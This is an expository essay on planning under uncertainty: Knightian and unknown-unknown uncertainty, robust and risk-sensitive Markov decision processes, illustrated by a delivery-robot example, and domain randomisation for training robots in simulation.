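# Open-world novelty and the failure of uncertainty models fixed in advance

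## Foreseen and unforeseen uncertainty

Planning under uncertainty means choosing an action before knowing how things will turn out. Economists, engineers, generals and robot designers often list what might happen, then look for the action that does well across the list. This can fail when something happens that isn't on the list. Suppose a woman with a morning flight looks up the driving time and adds forty minutes for traffic and twenty for the security queue. When she reaches the airport, she learns that a power failure has closed the terminal for the day. The extra hour was a sensible allowance for the delays she had thought of, but it doesn't help with the closure.

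Researchers in artificial intelligence call an event like the closed terminal a novelty. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defines a novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software.

### States, outcomes and probabilities

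Modelling uncertainty starts with a table. In an introduction to decision theory, the philosopher Johanna Thoma draws one for somebody wondering whether to live on a boat. The rows are the possible actions, and the columns are states of the world, meaning conditions that the person cannot control but that matter to the choice. Each cell holds the outcome of one action in one state.

| | The boat is seaworthy | The boat is unseaworthy |
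|---|---|---|
| Move aboard | A dry life afloat | A life afloat, with damage from storms |
| Stay ashore | Life as usual | Life as usual |

Each column then needs a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dry life afloat is worth 10 to this person, storm damage −20 and life as usual 0. If the boat has an 80 per cent chance of being seaworthy, the average value of moving is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, which is better than staying home. If the chance is below two thirds, staying home is better. Engineers call a single best guess like this, with one number for every probability, a nominal model.

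The sum is reliable only if the table is right. The table's two columns cover whether the boat is seaworthy, but if the harbour bans residents, even a seaworthy boat won't lead to life on a boat. Bradley and Drechsler (2014), in *Types of uncertainty*, call this option uncertainty, meaning that the agent does not know what an act leads to in every state. They reserve "state space uncertainty" for an agent who does not know how to list all the states. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made such tables standard, himself confined the method to "small worlds", where one can "look before you leap", as opposed to a "grand world", where one must "cross the bridge when you come to it". The blog Eight to Late (2015) quotes this contrast by way of Bradley and Drechsler.

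### Known odds, unknown odds and missing outcomes

An urn holds red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so he puts the chance of drawing red at 75 per cent. Another knows the two colours but not their proportions, so he can list the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. If someone adds a green ball without telling either man, both men's lists of possible outcomes are incomplete, and the first man cannot discover this from his calculation, however exact it is.

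The example of the two men and the red and black balls comes from the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In practice, the difference is whether anyone can collect a group of similar cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* treats the breakage as a fixed cost, like wages. Fire insurance likewise turns losses into a fixed cost by pooling many building owners. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has no such group because his situation is nearly unique. He can only make an estimate, and perhaps a second estimate of how far to trust the first. Knight needed the distinction to explain profit. Competition turns a measurable risk into a cost, so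 only true uncertainty leaves a gap between what a business spends and what it earns.

Knight allowed every gradation between an insurable hazard and a unique judgment, though some of his followers draw a sharper line. He thought the difference hardly affects conduct in a single isolated decision. Almost as an afterthought, he added occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they scarcely count as errors of judgment. Later readers disagree about how much weight to give these occurrences. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on the risks of advanced AI, takes Knight's uncertainty to cover events that people can list but not assign probabilities to, and uses John Kay and Mervyn King's phrase "radical uncertainty" for cases where people cannot even conceive of all the events. Townsend et al. (2024) read Knight as concerned with what is possible at all. "Knightian uncertainty"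 is now used both for events whose probabilities are unknown and for outcomes that nobody has thought of.

When the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, mathematics can still guide a choice. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a software agent chooses between two arms of a gambling machine, each of which pays 1 or 0. Arm one pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm two with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities before every pull, so past pulls give no information about the next one. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and chooses arm two. It keeps choosing arm two even if arm one has been paying better, because the mechanism could be using those payouts to lure it into a worse choice.

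The two ranges together make up an ambiguity set, which is the set of alternative models, chosen in advance, that a method protects against. A robust method picks the action with the best worst-case result across that set. A risk-sensitive method instead gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. Both methods need someone to specify the possible outcomes first. If arm two could also jam and keep the player's stake, the range from 0.4 to 0.8 would not account for that.

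Bruno de Finetti, Frank Ramsey and Savage took a probability to be a person's degree of belief, and one can have a degree of belief about a factory extension as easily as about a die. On that view, as *De Finetti on Uncertainty* points out, risk and uncertainty become indistinguishable. This is a serious objection to separating them when only the odds are missing. It is much weaker when the outcome is missing, because nobody has a degree of belief in something they have never thought of. A cautious person might set aside five per cent for "something else", but they could not assign it a payoff, so it could not be included in an expected-value calculation.

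### Unknown unknowns

Missing outcomes are popularly called "unknown unknowns", a term engineers already used in the 1950s. Donald Rumsfeld popularised it as US Secretary of Defense. On 12 February 2002 a reporter asked him about reports that no evidence tied Baghdad to supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In his reply, transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld distinguished "known unknowns", the things we know we do not know, from "unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know". His memoir, *Known and Unknown*, later gave an example of each. The exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme was a known unknown, a gap that the right questions might fill. The use of hijacked airliners as missiles on 11 September 2001 was an unknown unknown.

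Something unknown to one person may be known to another, as the plan was to the hijackers. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde illustrate this with a roulette wheel in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. A European wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. At an American table, the croupier knows about 00, but a player who has only ever heard of the European game does not. She gives each of the 37 numbers she knows a chance of 1 in 37. Those chances add up to one, so nothing remains for 00, which comes up on average once in 38 spins.

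Faulkner and colleagues distinguish this player, who knows only the European wheel, from one who knows both wheels and wrongly thinks the one in front of him is European. Both give 00 no chance, but he has thought of it and dismissed it. A glance at the wheel would correct him, while she has no reason to look. Designers make both mistakes, overlooking some possibilities and wrongly ruling out others.

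### Closed and open worlds, and models that leave out the truth

A setting is a closed world if the model or the training data covers everything that can happen, and an open world otherwise. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) explains that most traditional machine learning assumes a closed world, in which all the categories and data distributions that the system will encounter are known and stay fixed.

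Ordinary chess is closed because its rules settle every legal move before play starts. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) imagine a game of chess in which, halfway through and without warning, the rook begins to move like a bishop or a king. What a program had learned about the value of positions no longer applies. The three researchers propose a class of such games, in which the rules, rewards and available actions can change abruptly at any moment, to remedy what they regard as the field's neglect of Knightian uncertainty.

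A model can also fail when it includes every possible outcome. Model misspecification means that the true process is not among the models the agent considers. Suppose a gambler thinks a die is either fair or loaded so that six comes up half the time and each other face one time in ten. In fact the die is loaded in the same way towards one. Twenty typical throws give ten ones and two of every other face. If the gambler began with even odds between the two models and updates by Bayes' rule, the odds are now about 1,100 to 1 that the die is fair. This confidence grows with further throws, even though half of them land on one, because updating can only favour the better of the two models.

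### Friction

A list of dangers can also fail because there are too many to list. In *On War* (Book One, chapter 7), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz describes a traveller who expects to end the day with two easy stages by post-horse on a good road. At the last station but one there are no horses, or bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and a dark night, and the traveller is glad to reach any miserable lodging. Clausewitz says all of war is like this. He uses the term friction for the many small difficulties that make the simplest thing hard and that separate real war from war on paper. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general, rain turns a three-hour march into one of perhaps eight, and the least important man in a battalion can hold it up.

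Friction in war is a difficult test for a method that prepares only for listed dangers. Any officer could have listed fog and rain beforehand, but such difficulties can occur together. Thirty small mishaps, each of which may or may not occur, can combine in more than a billion ways. A planner who has prepared for each mishap only on its own has covered thirty-one of these combinations, including the one in which nothing goes wrong.

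Friction can be partly calculated, though. After enough campaigns, a commander may learn that marches take about twice as long as he would estimate from the map, and allow for this without knowing what will cause the delay. This is Knight's grouping of cases again, and it works as long as the next war resembles the earlier ones. Clausewitz is wary of assuming that it will, and compares every war to an unexplored sea full of rocks that the general has never seen.

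### Preparation, slack and adaptation

A plan for fog is preparation for a danger that somebody has named, like a detour for a road that often floods or a fire drill. The commander's extra hours are slack, meaning spare time, fuel, money or capacity that can absorb a loss from any cause, up to the size of the reserve. The traveller's extra hour served as both, because she meant it for traffic and queues but it would also have covered a flat tyre. The closed terminal delayed her by a day, which was more than the hour could absorb. If she had booked for the evening before, she might have lost only some sleep. Under a related idea that Knight calls "diffusion", a loss of a thousand dollars to each of a hundred people does less harm than a loss of a hundred thousand to one, even when nobody foresaw the cause.

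Adaptation comes after the event. It requires noticing that something has changed (detection), working out what changed (characterisation), and then recovering performance. The traveller, for example, reads the notice on the terminal door, finds out that the airport will stay shut all day, and catches a train.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for handling states that a learning program did not know existed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and it keeps a value for each action in each state it is aware of. If an action leads to a state it was unaware of, the usual algorithm has no values to compare there. Zhu and colleagues add the state, give it the average value of the states already known, and continue learning. They prove that the total loss, measured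 against the best possible policy, grows roughly as the square root of the number of attempts, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes that each attempt ends with a return to the starting state, so no surprise is fatal, and that an unknown state is, with high probability, worth no more than the average known one. Outside such a model, the agent needs something else, usually slack, to keep it going while it learns.

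The three compete for the same resources, so money spent guarding against one named danger is not available as a reserve against the others. In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience, meaning learning from error how to bounce back, is usually the better strategy. How well this applies to a given system depends on whether it can still learn after its errors.

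When a plan has met a surprise, we should ask exactly what its designers had modelled in advance, what happened outside that model, and what, if anything, helped the plan cope. The first answer has to be exact because a robot that keeps its footing on ice has shown little about handling surprises if its designers trained it on ice. A plan can do well because somebody foresaw the danger, because a reserve happened to be large enough, or because of quick learning afterwards, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

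## A delivery robot that plans for the worst case on its list

A delivery robot has to take a parcel across a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes in moving traffic, and a jam adds 30. A detour takes 18 minutes. The robot's designers have never recorded a delay on the detour, so they treat the 18 minutes as certain. They have recorded a jam on one bridge trip in ten, so the average crossing takes 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 13 minutes. On these figures the robot should take the bridge.

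Engineers model such a problem as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, a cost for each action, and the probability of each state that might come next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The robot's problem has five states: the depot, the bridge in moving traffic, the jammed bridge, the detour and the customer's door.

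The robot plans backwards from the door, where no time remains. It needs 10 more minutes from the moving bridge, 40 from the jammed bridge, and 18 from the detour. The value of the depot is the smaller of two averages, 13 minutes by the bridge and 18 by the detour. The general rule is the Bellman equation, which here sets a state's value equal to the time the best action takes plus the average value of the states that action may lead to.

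### A range in place of a single probability

The one in ten is only an estimate, and a small error in such an estimate can change which policy is best. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, therefore gave each action in each state a whole set of possible probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the same approach at about the same time, having started from the routing of aircraft. In a robust Markov decision process the planner imagines an opponent who sees the plan and then picks, from within the set, the probabilities that make it most expensive. Measured in minutes, the robust Bellman equation is

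v(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

Here v(s) is the value of state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s, a) is the ambiguity set for that action. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The ordinary Bellman equation uses a single p instead of taking the maximum over P(s, a).

Suppose the designers decide that the jam probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3. The bridge's worst average time is 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 19 minutes, while the detour still takes 18, so the robot switches to the detour. It would switch for any range whose upper end is above about 0.27, the probability at which both routes take the same time on average.

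If the true probabilities lie inside the set, this plan's average trip time is guaranteed to be no higher than the calculated value, and no other plan has a better worst case. In a shorter version of their work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui describe their policies as tolerating arbitrary changes in the probabilities "within given sets". The guarantee covers only the average, so a robot that accepted the bridge's worst average of 19 minutes could still spend 40 minutes on a particular trip.

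Designers can build the set from data by including every probability that their records do not rule out at a chosen confidence level. Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithm needs hardly more computation than ordinary planning, which helps to explain why engineers took up worst-case planning.

This speed depends on an assumption called rectangularity, under which the opponent's choice in one state does not limit its choices in other states. Suppose a longer route has two such bridges, each with its own 18-minute detour, and drivers who avoid one bridge crowd onto the other, so that the two jam probabilities always add up to 0.35. Crossing both bridges then takes an average of 20 + 0.35 × 30 = 30.5 minutes, however the traffic divides between them. A robust planner that allows each bridge a jam probability of 0.05 to 0.3 assumes 0.3 for both, although the two cannot be that high together. It calculates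 38 minutes for the bridges and chooses both detours, which take 36 minutes in total.

### The detour closes

One morning a burst water main closes the detour. The robot plans for the worst case in its range of 0.05 to 0.3, so it avoids the bridge and heads for the detour. It drives nine minutes to the barrier and nine minutes back, then crosses the bridge. The trip takes 28 minutes if traffic is moving and 58 if it isn't, or 31 on average if jams are still as frequent as the records suggest. A robot that used the single estimate of 0.1 would have gone straight to the bridge and averaged 13 minutes.

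More caution of the same kind would not have helped. The designers could raise the highest jam probability they allow all the way to certainty:

| Highest jam probability allowed | Worst average by the bridge | Worst average by the detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 minutes | 18 minutes | Bridge |
| 0.3 | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | Detour |
| 0.5 | 25 minutes | 18 minutes | Detour |
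| 1 | 40 minutes | 18 minutes | Detour |

The detour's column never changes because its cost doesn't depend on the jam probability. Widening the range of jam probabilities only makes the bridge look worse, so the robot favors the detour more strongly, even though that road has closed.

### Twenty minutes of slack

Suppose the operator promises delivery within 38 minutes, the planned 18 plus 20 of slack. On the morning of the burst main, the robot turns back, finds the bridge moving and arrives on time after 28 minutes. The same slack could instead have covered a 15-minute stop for a flat tyre or a 12-minute search for the right door.

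The reserve has limits, though. If the bridge is jammed when the robot gets back from the barrier, the trip takes 58 minutes and the parcel is 20 minutes late. A 12-minute delay for a flat tyre and an 11-minute delay for a wrong address would each fit within the reserve, but together they exceed it. The 20 spare minutes also won't recover the robot if it tips over the embankment, though a second robot might.

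The robot still has to plan for jams, even with the slack. A trip over a jammed bridge takes 40 minutes, two more than the operator promised, so a robot that relied on the slack and always took the bridge would be late on one trip in ten.

However, keeping 20 minutes of slack in the timetable after every trip cuts the number of deliveries that fit in an eight-hour shift from 26 to 12, leaving aside the journeys back. In the model, the detour always takes 18 minutes, so a robot on the detour is never late and the slack has no benefit, whatever range the designers choose for jams. An optimiser using that model to cut costs would remove the slack first.

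### The worst fifth of cases

Risk-sensitive methods keep the single estimate of each probability and weight the outcomes instead. A common method uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which banking regulators also use. At a level of 20 per cent, CVaR is the average outcome over the worst 20 per cent of cases. Out of 100 bridge trips, ten meet a jam and take 40 minutes. The worst twenty trips are those ten plus ten ordinary 10-minute trips, so they average 25 minutes. The detour's CVaR is 18 minutes, so a robot that minimises CVaR at this level takes the detour.

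Half of those worst twenty trips met a jam, compared with a tenth of all trips. Picking out the worst fifth therefore has the same effect as raising the jam probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and 10 + 0.5 × 30 is again 25. In general, CVaR at level α is the worst average that can be reached by multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor from 0 to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. At 20 per cent, the largest factor is 5. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe 1/α as a perturbation budget.

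A risk-sensitive planner of this kind is thus a robust planner whose ambiguity set contains reweighted versions of the nominal model. Takayuki Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012) proves this for plans with many steps. If the planner applies CVaR afresh at every step, its best policy is also the best robust policy when each transition probability may rise to as much as 1/α times its nominal value. Osogami proves a similar result for planners that minimise the average of an exponential function of cost. In that case, the opponent may move away from the nominal model but incurs a penalty based on relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another.

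Applying CVaR at every step can be very pessimistic. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, took the CVaR of the whole trip's cost and showed that it also equals a worst-case average. The opponent has one budget for the entire trip, and the product of its multipliers along any path cannot exceed 1/α.

A robot crosses two bridges, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being jammed, and the level is set at 10 per cent. If the level applies to each step separately, the opponent can make both jams certain, and the trip takes 80 minutes. If it applies to the whole trip, the worst tenth of cases consists of the 1 per cent with two jams and 9 per cent with one, which average 53 minutes.

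Finding the best plan for the whole-trip version proved harder than Chow and colleagues thought. They published an algorithm for it, which other researchers adopted. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, gave a small counterexample in which the algorithm returns an inferior plan however finely it divides up the risk levels. Godbout and Durand then found a problem in which no single policy of this type is best for every starting level of risk, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level. Neither result affects the link between CVaR and robustness, which holds for any given plan.

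### Zero times five

Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so it can't raise a probability of zero. Because the designers gave a closed detour zero probability, the detour's CVaR is 18 minutes at every level, even when the planner considers only the single worst outcome in its model. Godbout and Durand note that the reweighting "only affects events with nonzero probability".

Many robust methods have the same limitation. Ambiguity sets are commonly built by including every distribution whose relative entropy from the nominal model is below some threshold. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, such a set excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the nominal model. Raising the threshold does not add those distributions.

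Some uncertainty sets allow a positive probability for an outcome that has never been recorded, provided the outcome is on the list. Suppose the designers add a state called "detour closed", which costs the robot nine minutes out and nine back, and their records show 50 trips without a closure. Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter paper includes a set that contains every distribution under which the recorded data would not be too unlikely. At 95 per cent confidence, 50 trips without a closure are compatible with a closure probability of up to about 4 per cent. The detour's worst-case average time is then 18.7 minutes, slightly better than the bridge's 19. The robot chooses the same road as before, but it now has a planned response if it reaches a barrier.

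A contamination set goes further because it can give probability to a state that nobody has ever observed. In the form given in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), the planner trusts the nominal model for most of the probability and lets the opponent distribute the rest over the states in any way. But someone must already have listed the unobserved state, its cost, and the actions the robot can take there.

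### Sets with a distance

Wasserstein ambiguity sets are the least limited by the list. Each one contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the nominal distribution. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

Suppose the outcomes are trip times, the distance between two outcomes is their difference in minutes, and the radius is 2. The nominal model puts all the detour's probability on 18 minutes. Moving 5 per cent of it to 58 minutes takes 0.05 × 40 = 2 units of work, so the set includes a one-in-twenty chance of a 58-minute trip that nobody has recorded. This is a gain over reweighting. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) states the general result that, if all distances are finite, a Wasserstein set of any positive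 radius includes, for every outcome, distributions that give it some probability. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) adds that the set is also a meaningful confidence region for the true distribution when the radius suits the amount of data.

The designers still choose the distance, and the robot's route depends on that choice. With distance in minutes and a radius of 2 for both routes, the worst average is 20 minutes by the detour and 15 by the bridge, so the robot chooses the bridge again. It would choose the bridge at any shared radius, because the radius adds the same amount to each route's worst average. The bridge is the right choice on the morning of the burst main, but the robot no longer has its special protection against jams.

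If the designers instead measure distances between states of the road, they must decide how far "closed" is from "open". With a radius of 2, a distance of 40 allows a closure probability of at most 5 per cent, while a distance of 4 allows up to 50 per cent. The designers can't use the records to choose the distance, since the road has never closed. Any outcome that the scale can't represent, such as the robot ending up in the river when the scale is minutes of travel, is still missing.

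The Wasserstein sets in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm* show this dependence, since they contain distributions over a fixed list of states, with the distances between states given in advance. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) ties the radius of the set to the agent's uncertainty about its model. In another variant, the transition probabilities are redrawn in each period from a distribution that is itself uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this problem reduces to an ordinary robust one with a single set of transition probabilities.

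### Bus engines

Planning with a wide set also gives worse results when nothing unusual happens. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, measured this loss on a well-known problem from economics. Harold Zurcher, who managed the maintenance of a bus fleet, had to decide every month whether to replace each bus's engine or do basic maintenance, which becomes more expensive with the miles run since the last replacement. He did not know how far a bus would run in the following month. The economist John Rust analysed the fleet's records in 1987, and Blesch and Eisenhauer used 4,292 monthly observations of 37 buses from those records. In about 60 per cent of months a bus ran between 5,000 and 10,000 miles, and in 1.2 per cent it ran more.

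Blesch and Eisenhauer built relative-entropy sets around these estimates and set their size by a confidence level between 0 and 1. At 0, the planner treats the estimates as true. At 0.95, with 55 readings for each mileage level, the worst-case chance of a month above 10,000 miles rises from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent. As a result, for a bus at 75,000 miles, the robust rule chooses maintenance over a new engine 43 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the rule based on the plain estimates.

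They then simulated 1,000 buses for 100,000 months. When mileage followed the worst case of the 0.95 set, the plain rule did about 14 per cent worse than forecast. The robust rules did better than the plain rule only when the truth was some way from the estimates. The rule built for 0.5 did so once mileage followed the worst case of a set larger than 0.2, and the rule built for 0.95 did so only for sets larger than 0.5.

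Blesch and Eisenhauer next asked how much robustness a planner should choose before seeing any data. They went through a grid of possible true mileage patterns, drew 100 samples of 55 readings from each, and scored rules built for sets of every size. None of their three scoring methods favoured a very wide set. The best confidence level was 0.36 for a planner who cares about the worst true pattern, and 0.1 for one who wants to limit regret, the shortfall from what perfect knowledge would have achieved. For a planner who gives all patterns equal weight, it was 0, meaning no robustness at all.

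The size of these effects does not carry over to a real depot. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs above the estimates from the records, because at the estimated costs uncertainty about mileage had little effect on decisions. They also assumed rectangularity, although in their simulation one mileage pattern governs every bus at every mileage. They note that this assumption rules out learning about future ambiguity from past experience. The delivery robot's range would therefore stay at 0.05 to 0.3 even after thirty jams in thirty crossings, until somebody estimated it again.

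The sets also include only monthly distances that occur in the records, so a month of 30,000 miles has zero probability at every confidence level. The model also has no state for a law that takes the engines off the road.

### What a wide set can cover

Robust planning still does what it was designed to do. Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui set out to protect policies against errors in estimated probabilities, and they proved that the protection holds inside the set. Such errors are common because most planners have too little data and use the estimates anyway. The closed detour was outside the set, so the guarantee did not cover it.

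A set can also cover causes that its designers never considered. The robot's model includes a 30-minute delay for a jam on the bridge and a range for how often it happens, but no cause. The designers may have been thinking of rush hour, but if a railway strike puts more cars on the road and the bridge jams one day in four, that is still within the range, which goes up to 0.3. A model that describes dangers by their effects covers more causes than one that lists the causes, provided it includes those effects.

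The best support here for this defence comes from an experiment by Chow and colleagues. A simulated vehicle crossed a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and 5 per cent of its moves went in a random direction. One plan minimised average cost and the other minimised CVaR at a level of 11 per cent. They computed both plans from the correct map, then shifted each obstacle into a neighbouring cell with a probability of one half and ran each plan 400 times. The average-cost plan failed more than 120 times and the CVaR plan 5 times. On the runs that succeeded, the CVaR plan had a cost about 4 per cent higher.

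The likely explanation for this result is that the CVaR plan kept its distance from obstacles because a random move might push the vehicle into one, and that distance was also enough when an obstacle had moved by one cell. The link between CVaR and robustness does not explain the result, because the vehicle's map gives a free cell zero probability of holding an obstacle, and reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. The test kept each obstacle within one cell of its mapped position, so it gives no evidence about how the plan would handle an obstacle in a part of the grid that the map showed as open.

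## Robots trained in randomised simulations

The simulated vehicle's caution happened to protect it against a slightly wrong map, and robot designers try to get this effect on purpose. They often train a robot in simulation, where it can fall a million times without breaking. The training produces a policy, here a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. No simulator matches reality exactly, so a robot trained in only one simulated world may fall over if the real floor is more slippery or a motor is weaker than in the simulation.

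Domain randomisation varies the simulated world during training by drawing new values for a list of physical quantities, and the policy has to cope with whatever values are drawn. For example, *ViLoMan* (2026), a training method for humanoid robots, varies the friction coefficient between foot and floor from 0.3 (slippery) to 1.2 (very grippy). It also shifts the centre of mass by up to 3 centimetres along each axis and varies the stiffness of the leg joints from half the nominal value to double.

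Training maximises the policy's average score over all these worlds. Unlike robust planning, domain randomisation gives no guarantee, even for worlds inside its ranges.

Randomisation does help robots work outside the simulator. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived 95 per cent of its simulated runs, at least as many as the policies trained with it. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomisation produced strong vibrations and fell immediately.

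### Learning which world it is in

Suppose a robot arm has to slide a box 40 centimetres to a mark. The box weighs either one kilogram or two, and the robot can't weigh it. A shove that sends the light box to the mark moves the heavy one only 10 centimetres, because the distance falls with the square of the mass. A policy without memory has to settle on one compromise shove for both weights. A policy with memory can shove once and, if the box stops after 10 centimetres, shove about 1.7 times as hard to cover the remaining 30.

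Nobody has to program this. The weight changes from run to run and the policy isn't given its value, so networks that make use of the first shove score better, and training reinforces this behaviour. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a more explicit version. In simulation, the designers give the policy the robot's true masses and joint limits. They then train a second network to estimate these values from the robot's recent movements, and on the real robot the policy uses these estimates instead.

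### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI ran the best-known test of these ideas. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network had to turn them without dropping the cube.

The team had spent months tuning the ranges by hand in an earlier project, but this time they automated the job. Training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the program set one quantity to the edge of its current range, drew the others at random, and recorded how well the policy did. The edge moved outwards by a fixed step if the average result was good enough, and back if it was poor. By the end, after about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the cube's width ranged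 from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8).

On the real hand, each policy had ten attempts at a sequence of 43 steps, which is as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. With sensors inside the cube, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six attempts and all of it in two. When the hand had only cameras to read the cube, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished. A policy trained with the hand-tuned ranges completed 1.8 steps on average.

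Part of that gap came from extra training, because the best policy had trained for months and on more computers. An automatically widened policy that trained for the same two weeks as the hand-tuned one averaged 3.8 steps and never reached the halfway point either. A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, gives a fairer comparison because both policies trained for about 14 days. In simulation they scored almost the same, with 42.5 successes in a row for the hand-tuned ranges and 40.5 for the automatic ones, out of a possible 50. On the real hand, the hand-tuned policy scored 2.7 and the automatic one scored 13.3.

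Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the hand in ways it had not been trained for. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked it with a pen and a toy giraffe. It still managed several turns under each condition, but they did not count its successes, so the tests do not measure how much worse it became. Some of these disturbances resembled the training. A glove changes the friction of the fingers, which the team had already varied. They had also added random disturbances to stand in for physical effects that the simulator left out, and a poke with a pen may have a similar effect. The strapped fingers are harder to explain in this way.

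The team measured adaptation more carefully in simulation, running 10,000 trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then became rarer as the trial went on, but the policy never did as well as it did with every joint working.

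### Past the edge of the range

Newer experiments test policies on values that the training left out. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kilograms, with loads from −1 to 3 kilograms (a negative load makes the robot lighter) and friction from 0.4 to 1.2. They then tested it in a different simulator, once with a load of 15 kilograms and once on a floor with a friction of 0.25. The score is the share of 100 ten-second walking commands that the robot completed without a failure.

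| Policy | 15 kg load | Friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges that include both tests | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges, with conditions inferred from recent movement | 70% | 95% |
| Trained for the load and friction estimated from test data | 96% | 0% |
| Narrow ranges, then retrained on data from the test conditions | 97% | 99% |

Performance fell quickly outside the narrow ranges. At a friction of 0.25, not far below 0.4, the policy failed on almost half of the commands. Dai and colleagues tested only one value beyond each range, so their results do not show how performance declines between the edge of the range and that value.

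Widening the ranges created a different problem. After practising with loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction as low as 0.05, the policy settled on a deep crouch, walking on its knees. This kept it stable, but the researchers wanted upright walking and scored it as a failure. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that ranges that are too broad make policies cautious without fixing the failures that robots have in use. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot as accurately as possible first, then randomising only around what remains uncertain. A robust planner whose uncertainty set is too wide is similarly overcautious in ordinary conditions.

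The policy trained on estimates failed on every command because its designers had trained it for the wrong environment. Their fitting procedure put the friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25.

To produce the most successful policy, the researchers collected about 30 minutes of data under the new conditions, used it to correct a learned model of how the robot moves, and continued the training inside that model. On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on a sheet of oiled plastic. The retrained policy succeeded in four of the five trials with the load and all five on the plastic. This adaptation depended on people who knew that the conditions had changed and could gather data before the robot had to perform.

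Robust reinforcement learning trains policies to withstand disturbances, for example by pitting them against a simulated opponent. Its benchmarks allow similar comparisons across many tasks. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a set of more than 60 tasks in which a program can disturb what the agent observes, what it does or how its surroundings behave. In one experiment, they added random noise to the readings or actions of a simulated running robot, either during both training and testing or only during testing. Performance dropped quickly as the noise grew, especially when the training had not included it.

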